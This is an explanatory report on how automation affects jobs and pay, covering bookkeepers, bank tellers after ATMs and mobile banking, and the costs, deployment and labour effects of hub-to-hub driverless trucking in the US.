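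The causation behind these correlations could also run the other way, for example if employers added harder tasks to jobs that already paid well. Autor and Thompson therefore predicted the effect of computers on each occupation by calculating how its average expertise would change if all the routine tasks it had in 1977 vanished. Routine tasks made up about half of all tasks in 1977, but two-thirds of those that later disappeared and only a sixth of the new ones. Pay later rose in the occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it.

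The same test for employment works only without four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of factory machine operators. Those jobs almost vanished because of automation and foreign trade. The theory assumes that some work always stays with people, so it explains little about jobs that disappear.

### What the bookkeepers' raise does and doesn't prove

The theory is about relative pay. Real pay across all workers rose by roughly a quarter between 1980 and 2018, so bookkeepers' 39% real rise was a gain of about a tenth relative to workers overall, while stock clerks' relative pay fell by nearly a third. If average hours per worker stayed the same, employers' total spending on bookkeepers' wages nevertheless fell by about 5%, and their spending on stock clerks' wages more than doubled.

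Few of the bookkeepers of 1980 were still working in 2018, so the raise mostly went to people who became bookkeepers later. Thompson points out in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that employers can shrink an occupation like this by not replacing the people who leave. That avoids layoffs but hurts people who would otherwise have been hired. Autor and Thompson tried to separate raises for the workers who stayed from changes in who does the job, but their data weren't precise enough.

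Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for what happened to bookkeepers. Their model assumes that demand is elastic, but a firm needs only so much bookkeeping. If software doubles what each clerk can do, the firm may employ fewer clerks. Average pay could then rise because the least skilled clerks lost their jobs first. In that case the jobs would have disappeared even if every former bookkeeper had been fully qualified for the remaining work.

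Growing demand for people to move goods could explain the additional stock clerk jobs, but on its own it would have raised pay. Instead, pay fell while employment nearly tripled, as happens when a job opens to many more people.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers are excluded from the routine-task test because every task they had in 1977 counts as routine, so the calculation leaves them with no work. Yet tellers still had plenty of work for decades after cash machines arrived.

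*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) describes how cash machines affected bank tellers in the US. Banks began installing the machines in the 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s, and the country eventually had more than 400,000. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, which had been among tellers' most common tasks. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers an average urban branch needed fell from 20 to 13. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, and the number of teller jobs nationally didn't fall.

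Bessen adds that the tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses that the bank could sell profitable services to. He compares them with 19th-century weavers. Power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%, but cheaper cloth sold so much better that the number of weaving jobs grew.

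The effect of cash machines on teller jobs depends on why the new branches opened. At the average rates of change, 100 urban branches with 20 tellers each in 1988 would have become 143 branches with 13 tellers each by 2004, reducing the number of tellers from 2,000 to 1,859. If the extra branches opened only because of cash machines, the machines eliminated about 140 jobs. If all of them would have opened anyway, the 143 branches would have employed 2,860 tellers without the machines, so the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs.

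Deregulation also led banks to open branches. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes a forty-year expansion before the financial crisis, in which large banks bought smaller ones and opened branches in new areas as governments lifted restrictions on where banks could operate. Bessen himself gives deregulation part of the credit, in a passage quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. The truth is probably between the two extremes in the example, with the machines eliminating some teller jobs and the expansion hiding the loss.

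### When the growth ended

Bessen's account was already out of date when he published it, because teller employment had been falling for years. The official counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, its May 2007 and May 2011 editions, and the bureau's estimates for 2023. The 2025 figures come from the bureau's current profile of the occupation, where the job counts have a slightly different basis.

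| Year | Tellers | Median hourly pay (not adjusted for inflation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | $9.81 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | $11.02 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | $11.82 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | $18.10 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | $20.69 |

The number of tellers grew by 15% between 2002 and 2007, then fell by 44% by 2023. The bureau projects another 13% fall by 2035, to 294,500. It still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Job postings for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, so new hiring has shrunk faster than the occupation.

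Pay doesn't fit Bessen's account very well either. If the remaining tasks had become much more valuable, tellers' pay should have pulled ahead during the boom, but median pay rose only 12% from 2002 to 2007, slightly less than consumer prices. From 2007 to 2023 it rose 64%, while prices rose by a little under half. Like bookkeepers, tellers became fewer and better paid, but there is little sign that the job came to require more expertise. Banks still require only a high school diploma and short training on the job.

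Some of the valuable work may have gone to other people. According to the bureau's profile, tellers may recommend a product such as a loan, but they refer interested customers to other staff. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard says that as branches turned towards customer relationships, banks hired more loan officers, credit analysts and personal bankers. Loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree and earn a median of $76,690 a year, compared with $43,030 for tellers. Banks could therefore separate selling from handling cash, and many tellers were left with the lower-paid work of handling cash.

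### Why customers stopped coming

The Vanguard economist blames mobile banking for most of the later decline. Cash machines automated one task, but phone apps removed the need to go to the bank. By 2025 only 9% of customers said they mainly banked at a branch, down from 36% in 2007. Cheaper cloth had helped weavers because people wanted more of it, but cheaper branches helped tellers only while customers had a reason to visit.

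The timing only partly supports this. The total number of branches peaked in 2010 and its decline sped up around 2015, which fits the spread of smartphones. But the number of tellers had already fallen by a tenth between 2007 and 2011, before most branch closures. The financial crisis may explain that first drop, and the Vanguard commentary also says technology wasn't the only cause.

Narayanan and colleagues studied which branches banks closed between 2001 and 2023. They compared branches of the same bank in the same year, and estimated how much the bank earned at each one by paying depositors less than the market interest rate. Closures were more common in places where residents were educated and owned shares. These customers move their money when another bank offers a better rate, so the bank earns less from them. They also visit branches less. Local demand for loans explained very little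 about which branches closed. The pattern became much stronger after the pandemic pushed more people to bank online.

This is good evidence about which branches close first, but weaker evidence about why there are fewer overall, because comparing branches within one bank leaves out anything that affects all of its branches equally. Other researchers cited by Narayanan and colleagues blame one such factor, the very low interest rates after 2008, which shrank the profit that banks made on deposits everywhere. Narayanan and colleagues consider technology the main driver, and the case for it is strong. But nobody has shown how many of the roughly 270,000 lost teller jobs are due to phones, and how many to low rates, mergers or machines inside the branch.

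The tellers' history shows that job counts can mislead people about the effects of partial automation. An economist looking at the counts in 2007 would have concluded that automating the core of the job had done tellers no harm. Tellers lost jobs later because a different technology removed customers' need for the tasks they still did.

### Automating the workers who earn more

Acemoglu and Restrepo used US data from 1980 to 2016 to test their theory that high pay attracts automation. Dizikes (2026) summarises the results for MIT News in *Study*.

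In this theory, a firm can profit from automation just by getting rid of rents, even if productivity falls. Suppose it pays a worker $30 an hour, similar workers earn $22 at other firms, and a machine can do the job for $26. The firm saves $4 an hour by buying the machine. But the machine uses $26 worth of resources to replace a worker who now produces $22 worth of output elsewhere, so the economy loses $4 an hour. If the firm had paid the worker $22, it wouldn't have bought the machine.

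Acemoglu and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age and ethnic background, and followed their pay as 49 industries automated. They estimated how much of the damage came from lost jobs and how much from firms replacing workers who earned more than similar workers did. Automation accounts for 52% of the growth in income inequality over the period they studied, and about 10 of those percentage points come from replacing these higher-paid workers. Within the affected groups, automation had the biggest effects on workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay. Many of the workers who lost out had no college degree but had unusually well-paid jobs.

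The estimated effect on productivity is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that this targeting cancelled out 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. Both results depend on how well the groups match similar workers. If the better-paid workers had skills that education and age don't reveal, then some of what looks like rent was payment for skill, and the targeting cancelled out less of the gains than estimated. The data also show which workers lost premiums, but not why managers bought the machines.

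Stock clerks earned more than bookkeepers in 1980 and much less in 2018. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to the loss of the expert tasks that had kept outsiders out of the job. But some stock clerks may also have earned rents, meaning pay above the going rate, and automation may have given their employers a way to stop paying the extra. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using average pay, because either could have produced the same fall.

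Why workers are paid well affects their bargaining power. Those with scarce expertise can take it to another employer, unless a machine can do the same task. A pay premium that comes from a strong union or a generous firm is lost when the worker leaves, and the larger it is, the more the firm saves by automating the work. The premium on the remaining work is safest where that work is also hard to automate, or where a contract or licensing rule limits automation.

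## Hub-to-hub trucking: how the trip is divided and what it costs

Economists have forty years of pay records for bookkeepers and tellers but almost none for driverless freight, because Aurora only began hauling commercial loads without a driver in May 2025. Still, companies will choose which trips to split based on what splitting them costs, so that cost already gives some idea of how much driving people could keep.

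### One load from dock to dock

Suppose a factory in Fort Worth sends a trailer of canned food to a warehouse in El Paso, about 600 miles away. In the hub-to-hub model, which the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking describes, three tractors pull the trailer in turn. The factory loads the trailer, and a local driver takes it to a transfer hub near the highway. This leg is called the first mile, though it may be ten or twenty miles long. Hub staff inspect the trailer and couple it to a driverless tractor, which hauls it along the highway to a second hub outside El Paso. Staff there inspect and uncouple it, and another local driver takes it the last mile to the warehouse.

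Hub-to-hub trucking depends on drop-and-hook, in which a driver leaves one trailer and drives off with another. Without it, the local driver and the driverless tractor would each have to wait at the hub whenever the other ran late. Drop-and-hook requires carriers to have spare trailers and somewhere to park them.

Long-haul drivers also refuel and stop at weigh stations. According to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company had only recently begun testing its software on both tasks, with a person supervising. Until a truck can refuel at truck stops without a driver, it has to leave the hub with enough fuel for the whole leg or stop at a yard where someone can fill it up.

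### Why the highway came first

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups, even though highway driving looks easy to automate. Paxton describes highway driving as a well-defined task that mostly means following a known route. City streets add pedestrians, parked cars and tight turns into loading docks.

Part of the difficulty comes from the truck's speed and weight. A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs well over a hundred metres to stop, so its software has to spot a stalled car much earlier than a city taxi's software does. Aurora's newest laser sensor has a range of one kilometre, which the company says gives the truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. Weather and roadworks are also hard, and in May 2026 Aurora was still preparing its software to run without a driver in heavier rain and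 in the most complex construction zones.

Automation also pays best on highways, because the truck covers many miles between hand-offs. Trucking Dive (2025) reported that Aurora opened its Fort Worth–El Paso route in 2025 partly because carriers struggled to find drivers for it and a person can hardly finish it in a day.

Stopping at the hubs adds time as well as expense. Suppose trucks average 60 miles an hour, each local leg takes half an hour and each hub adds an hour, about as long as Aurora says it needs to prepare a truck. With a 200-mile highway leg, the trip takes 4 hours 20 minutes with one driver and 6 hours 20 minutes through the hubs. With a 1,000-mile leg, roughly Fort Worth to Phoenix, US rules require the driver to stop for ten hours after eleven hours of driving. The trip then takes 27 hours 40 minutes with one driver and 19 hours 40 minutes through the hubs. That eight-hour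 advantage shrinks if the trailer reaches the second hub at three in the morning and nobody can collect it until seven.

### Why short lanes fail

The table compares the cost of hauling a load on a short lane and a long one. It assumes that a conventional carrier charges $2.50 a mile door to door, that the factory and the warehouse are each ten miles from a hub, and that each local leg costs $150 for the driver and tractor. The highway leg costs either $1 or $2 a mile, including the cost of running the hubs.

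| | 200 highway miles | 600 highway miles |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, door to door | $550 | $1,550 |
| Through hubs, highway leg at $2 a mile | $700 | $1,500 |
| Through hubs, highway leg at $1 a mile | $500 | $900 |

The two local legs cost $300 whatever the length of the trip, and they replace only 20 miles of ordinary trucking, which would cost $50. The highway leg therefore has to save more than $250 for the hubs to pay off. If it costs $2 a mile, it saves 50 cents a mile, so it must be longer than 500 miles. If it costs $1 a mile, it saves $1.50 a mile, and the hubs pay off after about 167 miles.

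Conventional carriers usually charge more per mile for short trips, because the driver's waiting time at docks is spread over fewer miles. If the carrier charged $3.25 a mile on the short lane, the trip would cost $715, and using the hubs would cost slightly less, even at the $2 rate.

But the driverless truck costs more per mile on short trips too. Suppose hub labour costs $100 per load and the truck costs $900 a day whether it moves or not. If the truck needs two hours at a hub between trips, it can make four and a half 200-mile trips in 24 hours, or two 600-mile trips. Labour and truck together then cost $1.50 a mile on the short trip and about 92 cents on the long one. If $2 a mile is the right price for the long trip, the short one needs about $2.58, and the load costs around $817, so using the hubs is again more expensive.

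Garicano and colleagues would call the hub a cost of separating tasks. Most of that cost is the same for every load, so a 200-mile trip is a strong bundle and a 600-mile trip is a weak one, even though the driver does much the same work on both.

### Uber Freight's estimate and Aurora's prices

In 2022, Uber Freight, which matches shippers with trucking companies, used carriers' past prices to estimate how many lanes would suit this model. *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking* estimates that hub-to-hub would be "feasible to all stakeholders" on 80% of lanes if the middle mile costs $1 a mile, and on 40% if it costs $2. That cost covers the driverless trucks and the hubs but not the local legs. The company also estimated that driverless trucks could immediately serve 25 billion miles a year of long-distance freight in standard enclosed trailers.

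Uber Freight hoped to sell space on these trucks, so it had reason to be optimistic. A share of lanes also differs from a share of freight, since a few busy lanes can carry more than hundreds of quiet ones. The estimate is most useful for showing the effect of price, since doubling the cost per mile halves the number of viable lanes.

Aurora now aims to earn more than $2 a mile when it provides the whole transport service, controlling the truck and paying for the insurance, and more than 85 cents when the customer owns the truck and subscribes only to the software and support, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The full-service price is closer to Uber Freight's expensive case than to its cheap one. Because of general inflation since 2022, a $2 price is a little more competitive now than it would have been then, although freight rates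 don't always follow other prices.

Customers' payments do not cover the cost of the service. In the first quarter of 2026 Aurora earned $1 million in revenue and spent $6 million providing the service, before research and overheads. Investors are covering the gap for now. The company expects the cost per mile to fall as it adds trucks, and expects its second-generation sensors and computers to cost half as much as the first.

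The 85-cent subscription is harder to compare, because the customer still has to buy the truck and the fuel. Suppose a conventional carrier spends 95 cents a mile on the driver and 75 cents on fuel and maintenance, and pays $60,000 a year for the truck and its insurance. At 100,000 miles a year, the total is $2.30 a mile. Replacing the driver with the subscription lowers it to $2.20. If the driverless truck covers 200,000 miles a year, the cost falls to $1.90, because the $60,000 is spread over twice as many miles.

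In this example, three-quarters of the 40-cent saving comes from keeping the truck moving and the rest from replacing the driver. The actual saving is probably somewhat smaller, since trucks wear out with mileage as well as age.

Aurora's early results support the mileage. Aurora (2025) told investors that one of its trucks covered nearly 18,000 miles in a single month, and by spring 2026 the trucks it ran for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week. At that rate, a truck would cover over 200,000 miles a year, compared with the roughly 100,000 miles per driver implied by Uber Freight's projection that 18 billion miles of freight would need 180,000 drivers. That is still only about 570 miles a day, or less than ten hours of driving at 60 miles an hour, so the trucks are stationary for more than half the day. Shorter hub stops and better-matched loads could lower the cost further.

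### How many trucks are running

In October 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks on the road and planned to have ten by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). They had covered a little over 100,000 miles. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026. According to Paxton, the total passed 370,000 in April, when Aurora had 12 routes and seven customers for its driverless trucks, and reached 440,000 by June.

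Between January and April the fleet therefore added about 40,000 miles a month, which two or three trucks could cover at the Werner pace, and the service was still very small in mid-2026.

Most of those miles also had a person on board. Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cab a couple of weeks after the first driverless runs in May 2025. Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that it did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). To run trucks without observers, Aurora bought International tractors and had the engineering firm Roush fit them with Aurora's equipment.

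Aurora (2026) announced in its second-quarter results that these trucks were on the road with nobody behind the wheel. The company reports no collisions in which its software was at fault. That is encouraging but not yet much evidence about fatal crashes, because large trucks in the US have fewer than two of them for every 100 million miles.

Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks running by the end of 2026, and customers had claimed all 200 by July. It expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. At that rate, Roush would build 250 trucks in three months, which leaves little room for delay.

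Aurora equates 200 trucks with about $80 million of revenue a year. That is $400,000 a truck, or 200,000 miles at $2 a mile, so the forecast assumes that the whole fleet will average about as many miles per truck as the Werner trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora sees ’27 revenues jumping 150% versus late this year* (2026) reported that in October Aurora forecast further growth for 2027. The carrier Hirschbach has said it intends to buy and operate 500 trucks from 2027, but as of May it had not signed a final contract with Aurora.

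Even 200 trucks at that pace would cover 40 million miles a year, or 0.16% of Uber Freight's 25 billion.

Volvo is at an earlier stage. It builds its autonomous trucks in its own factory, and they use Aurora's software to haul freight for customers in Texas. In spring 2026, a person still supervised the trucks on the new route between Dallas and Oklahoma City. Volvo plans to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027 and to build hundreds of the trucks that year.

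Kodiak, Aurora's main American rival, started off the highway and runs trucks for oilfield customers in the Permian Basin in west Texas and New Mexico. It logged 40,000 hours of paid driverless work in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haberler's *Kodiak AI hisseleri yükseldi* (2026), a Turkish news report. A quarter has about 2,200 hours, so that takes at least 18 trucks working day and night. By this measure Kodiak has more driverless experience than Aurora, but not in long-haul freight.

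Kodiak has promised to run trucks on highways without a driver by the end of 2026. In September it said its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe enough to run unsupervised, was 93% ready (Kodiak AI, 2026). Its founder and chief executive, Don Burnette, repeated the year-end date in an interview later that month (Hays, 2026, *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*). In October the company announced an order from DTL Transport (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*). But on 1 December Kodiak was still nearing its first driverless highway run, according to Fisher (2026, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*).

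Both companies are also preparing to expand west. In August they received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, Popa reported, while the Teamsters' lawsuit against the rules was pending. The state's required testing must be done with a driver in the truck, according to Aurora.

### Will the hubs last?

Aurora is already moving away from the original hub-to-hub design. In May 2026 it expected most of that year's revenue to come from trips between customers' own facilities. It was preparing to run trucks into the yards of the carriers Hirschbach, Werner and Detmar. Its software also handles some city driving, including seven miles of streets between a Houston site and the highway.

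Revenue is small so far. Aurora forecast $14 million to $16 million for 2026, more than half of it in the fourth quarter, so "most" of it could be as little as $7 million or $8 million from a handful of sites.

A trip between customer facilities doesn't always remove the local drivers either, because many of Aurora's customers are trucking companies. If a driverless truck goes from one Hirschbach yard to another, the yards serve as hubs in place of Aurora's terminals, and someone still has to bring the freight from the factory to the first yard and take it from the second yard to the warehouse. A local leg disappears only when the driverless truck goes straight to the place where the freight starts or ends, such as a factory or a distribution centre.

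Where that is possible, the savings are large, especially on short lanes. If the driverless truck in the earlier example covered the whole trip at $2 a mile, the short lane would cost $440, compared with $700 through the hubs and $550 with a human driver. The long lane would cost $1,240, compared with $1,500 through the hubs and $1,550 with a human driver. Skipping the hubs can therefore make a driverless truck cheaper than a human driver on a 200-mile lane.

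But the company has to prepare each site by mapping the yard, testing the route from the highway and arranging for someone to couple and inspect the truck. Suppose this costs $100,000 for the two ends of a lane. Going direct saves $260 a load, so the work pays for itself after 385 loads. That takes just over four months on a lane with three loads a day, and 32 years on a lane with one load a month. Sites with steady, heavy traffic will probably go direct first, and small factories will keep their local drivers for much longer.

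The work at the end of the trip matters as much as the number of loads. McLane's restaurant deliveries involve narrow streets and several stops, and someone has to bring the food inside. Susan Adzick, who runs McLane's restaurant business, says its drivers will stay focused on the last mile and remain "the face of our company to customers". McLane has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because a driverless truck would arrive with nobody to unload it.

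Carriers' preferences can also keep the split in place. Hirschbach's chief executive, Richard Stocking, expects the software to drive the longer and less desirable routes and to give the company's drivers more flexibility. This arrangement suits a carrier that already has yards and local drivers.

Other developers may keep the highway-only design for longer. FleetOwner reported in October that Burnette has talked about giving highway work priority at Kodiak. A company that sells only the highway leg can open new lanes without learning the layout of every customer's site, but its customers have to pay for the local legs. Volvo is trying to do both highway-only trips and trips all the way to customers' sites. Sasko Cuklev, who runs on-road operations at its autonomous trucking business, said the latter take more operational precision.

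Direct trips could also raise the cost per load at the remaining hubs. Suppose a hub costs $5,000 a day to run and handles 100 loads, or $50 a load. If the busiest customers' 50 loads start going direct, the cost rises to $100 for each remaining load. Some lanes that were barely profitable would then go back to a single human driver for the whole trip, and the local jobs at both ends would disappear.

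## Hub-to-hub trucking: drivers' pay, employment status and liability

There are too few driverless trucks to measure their effect on drivers' pay. If Aurora reached its target of 200 trucks and each covered 200,000 miles a year, they would do the work of about 400 long-haul drivers, out of roughly 2 million heavy-truck drivers in the US. The evidence on pay therefore consists of projections and data on what drivers in different kinds of trucking already earn.

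### How many hours of driving would be left

A 500-mile trip takes one driver about nine hours. If a driverless truck drives the highway portion, people still drive the two local legs, which might take three hours in all, including coupling the trailers. Freight volume would have to triple for drivers' total hours to stay the same.

Cheaper trucking would increase freight, but probably wouldn't triple it. Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, cites a University of Illinois estimate that driverless trucks could cut transport costs by 35%. If customers got the whole saving and demand had an elasticity of 1, they would ship 54% more, and drivers would have 4.6 hours of work for every nine they have now. Restoring all nine hours would require freight to triple, which would take an elasticity of about 2.5. One review of how strongly shippers switch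 between road and rail found values from 0.3 to 2. Trucks already carry about 70% of US freight by weight, which limits how much more they can take from trains.

A study published in 2022 did a similar calculation with real shipments. It covered about 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles from the federal government's 2017 Commodity Flow Survey. It used Google Maps to divide each route into highway, where trucks could average at least 50 miles an hour, and slower local roads, then added up the drivers' hours on each part, including the rest that federal rules require.

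If driverless trucks ran only in the southern states where companies were testing them, they could replace 10% of long-haul drivers' hours. If they also ran in the rest of the country from April to September, the share would rise to more than half. If they ran everywhere all year, it would reach 94%, and a 50% increase in freight would offset only about five percentage points of that loss.

The 94% figure leaves people 6% of the hours, far less than the third in the 500-mile example. This is partly because the researchers counted compulsory rest as drivers' hours, and on the local legs counted only driving, not coupling or waiting at docks. Including coupling and waiting would raise the human share, but not enough to make up for the highway hours.

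The researchers also interviewed nine people in the industry, five of them drivers. Drivers who haul full trailers usually earn by the mile and often get nothing for the waiting and paperwork at each end. At, say, 60 cents a mile, a driver who covers 500 miles in nine hours and spends two more waiting earns $300, or about $27 an hour. If the same eleven hours went on local loads totaling 150 miles, the driver would earn $90, or about $8 an hour. Employers would have to pay local drivers by the load or the hour instead, and the rate would depend on bargaining.

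Most of the drivers found short-haul work unattractive for this reason. One also didn't want to move closer to the new jobs, which would be near cities. About 40% of older truckers come from rural areas. The researchers acknowledge that nine interviews are too few to generalise from.

None of the drivers saw a major obstacle to automating the highway leg. They said the job had shrunk to little more than driving. Union contracts often contribute to this by excusing drivers from maintenance and unloading. This protects drivers from extra work but leaves a job that is easy to split, a weak bundle in Garicano's terms.

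### Which drivers would lose their jobs

Before that study, Viscelli (2018) had estimated in *Driverless?* that driverless trucks could replace 294,000 long-distance drivers. A labour research centre at Berkeley and the advocacy group Working Partnerships USA commissioned the report from Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania. The report divides trucking into segments with very different pay and conditions.

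| Segment | Drivers | Average yearly pay | Turnover | Union membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance, full truckload | 211,000 | $46,600–$53,700 | High | Low |
| Long-distance, less-than-truckload | 51,000 | $69,200 | Low | High |
| Long-distance, parcel | 32,000 | $59,700 | Low | High |
| Port | 75,000 | $28,800 (contractors), $35,000 (employees) | Low | Low |
| Local pickup and delivery | 878,000 | $35,600 | Varies | Varies |

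A less-than-truckload carrier combines several customers' shipments in one trailer. Its local drivers bring the freight to a terminal, and a long-distance driver takes the trailer to another terminal. These carriers already have the hand-offs that hub-to-hub trucking would otherwise have to create, so their long-distance jobs may be among the easiest to automate. Those jobs also pay more than most driving jobs, partly because of unions, and the higher pay gives employers the incentive to automate that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

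Viscelli expected online shopping and cheaper freight to create many local jobs, perhaps more than automation would eliminate. Over 100,000 of these jobs might involve moving trailers to and from hubs. But based on average earnings, a less-than-truckload driver who switched to local delivery would lose almost half their pay, and a typical truckload driver who became a port contractor would lose over 40%.

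Viscelli also expected companies to misclassify many of the new drivers, treating them as independent contractors while controlling their work as an employer does. Splitting the trip makes this easier. A long-haul carrier needs planning and a steady workforce to find each driver a series of loads that avoids empty miles and stays within the limits on hours. A ten-mile trip from a hub needs much less planning, so an app could offer it to whichever local driver will take it for the least money.

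Gittleman and Monaco (2020) put the upper limit on job losses at about 400,000, which is above Viscelli's figure but far below the one to two million in many news stories. They used a 2002 survey of how owners use their trucks to separate long-haul drivers from the rest, and argued that drivers who also deal with customers or do other tasks would probably keep their jobs. Much of the difference between estimates comes from how drivers are counted. Many own their trucks, and estimates of the number of long-haul drivers run from about 300,000 to 550,000.

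### The forecasts in 2026

So far, deployment looks most like the scenario limited to the southern states, where Aurora and Kodiak do their commercial hauling.

Local driving now looks less likely to stay with people for a long time. Viscelli wrote that many in the industry thought self-driving trucks might need several decades to handle local streets. But Jenkins reports that Gatik already uses driverless box trucks to deliver goods for Walmart and Tyson Foods, and that Einride runs driverless short-haul freight in Ohio. Aurora's move towards customers' own sites would also remove some local legs. Long-haul drivers who switch to local work may therefore face automation a second time.

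Viscelli preferred having a human driver lead a group of driverless trucks along the highway, which would keep some long-distance jobs and probably improve them. Indiana and Ohio are testing a version on Interstate 70, though it still has a driver in the second truck for safety. Aurora and Kodiak are instead trying to run trucks with nobody aboard.

Pay has risen since Viscelli's estimates, which date from 2018 or earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for heavy and tractor-trailer drivers at $43,680 in May 2018 and $57,440 in May 2024, a rise of 31%, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. But the bureau treats long-haul, local and port tractor drivers as one occupation, so its figures don't show whether the pay gaps between them have changed. The figures also leave out the self-employed, and according to Viscelli most port drivers are contractors.

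### The case that drivers would gain

If driverless trucks took over long-haul work, carriers might avoid many layoffs by hiring fewer new drivers, because so many drivers already leave. Annual turnover has been close to 100%, and most new drivers last less than a year. William Hall, who owns a container trucking firm at the Port of Oakland, says in ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026) that a trucking company's biggest problem is usually finding and keeping drivers.

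Local drivers also sleep at home. Part of a long-haul driver's pay compensates for weeks on the road, so a lower-paid local job can still be better. Drivers might reasonably disagree about whether a $10,000 pay cut is worth 200 more nights a year with their family.

The comparison of nine hours with three also leaves out the hub staff. Suppose they spend an hour on each load at each end, inspecting and preparing the truck. The table shows the hours of human work for every nine-hour trip that one driver makes today.

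| | Same freight | 54% more freight | 80% more freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drivers | 3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Local drivers and hub staff | 5 | 7.7 | 9 |

With hub staff included, freight has to grow by 80%, rather than triple, to keep total hours of work the same. Technicians, remote assistants and test drivers would add more work. This is the strongest argument against the forecasts of large job losses, but it depends on how much freight prices fall. The estimate of 54% growth assumes a 35% saving. In the earlier cost example for a truck owner who subscribes to Aurora's software, the saving was about 17%. At that saving, freight would grow by about a fifth, leaving roughly six hours of work for every nine before automation.

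The turnover argument is also much weaker for the union drivers. They tend to be older and stay for their whole careers, so an employer that automates quickly would have to lay them off or move them to other work. Carriers in the rest of the industry could also reduce turnover by paying drivers better.

Hub jobs may not go to drivers. The 2022 researchers thought these jobs could roughly make up for those lost at highway truck stops, which employed about 70,000 people, but doubted whether truck-stop workers would want the hub jobs or qualify for them.

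### Contractors, newcomers and strikes

Port trucking already looks much like the local part of hub-to-hub freight. Drivers take containers between the docks and nearby warehouses and often wait in long queues. By Viscelli's figures, contractors earn about 18% less than employees doing the same work. Some work the equivalent of two full-time jobs for less than the minimum wage, and some lose money after paying for their truck.

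For example, suppose a contractor earns $60 a load, pays $90 a day for the truck and its insurance, and spends $10 a load on fuel. If each load takes two hours, the driver does five in ten hours and keeps $160, or $16 an hour. If queues stretch each load to three hours and twenty minutes, the driver does three and keeps $60, or $6 an hour. The hub or the port loses almost nothing by making a contractor wait. A company that paid drivers by the hour would pay for the waiting itself, so it would have a reason to shorten the queue.

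The port evidence is old, and some of it is anecdotal. California passed a stricter test for contractor status in 2019, which began to apply to truckers in 2022, so conditions at its ports may have improved. Hub work could be better than port work if large carriers do most of it with their own employees, as Hirschbach and McLane plan to.

Competition for local jobs could also hold down pay. Many people who could get a commercial licence stay out of long-haul trucking because of the weeks on the road. More of them would apply for local tractor jobs, which require the same licence but let drivers go home at night, and they would compete with former long-haul drivers. Van delivery is open to even more people because it doesn't require a commercial licence.

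Hubs might give workers some new power. If each load takes an hour of hub work, about 13 people on eight-hour shifts can handle 100 loads a day. If they went on strike, trucks would arrive with nobody to inspect or uncouple them. A strike by a few long-haul drivers would not have a comparable effect, because they are spread across the country.

The small number of drivers could also weaken a strike, since managers could probably do the work of 13 people for a while. The developer could also send trucks to another yard or straight to customers. Local drivers who are contractors would have less protection, because federal labour law covers strikes only by employees, and contractors who jointly hold out for a higher price risk breaking antitrust law. Nobody has yet tested this at a driverless hub.

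### California's rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit

For now, drivers' unions have more influence over state laws than over hubs. California barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A developer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to run a commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 test miles in each phase, and FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* adds that 100,000 must be in California. Ten trucks each covering 100,000 miles a year would need six months to complete the first phase.

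Aurora, Kodiak and Gatik have permits for that phase. Popa reports that their trucks must also avoid roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route.

On 5 August the state's Teamsters union sued the DMV in Alameda Superior Court. The main issue is whether the department properly studied the economic effects of its rules on driverless trucks. State agencies must prepare a detailed impact assessment for any rule with costs or benefits of more than $50 million in its first year. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and expected no job losses, while the union puts direct costs at almost $288 million. The union is asking the court to set the rules aside and order the full assessment. A union win would probably delay driverless trucks in California, but it wouldn't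 settle whether the state can allow them.

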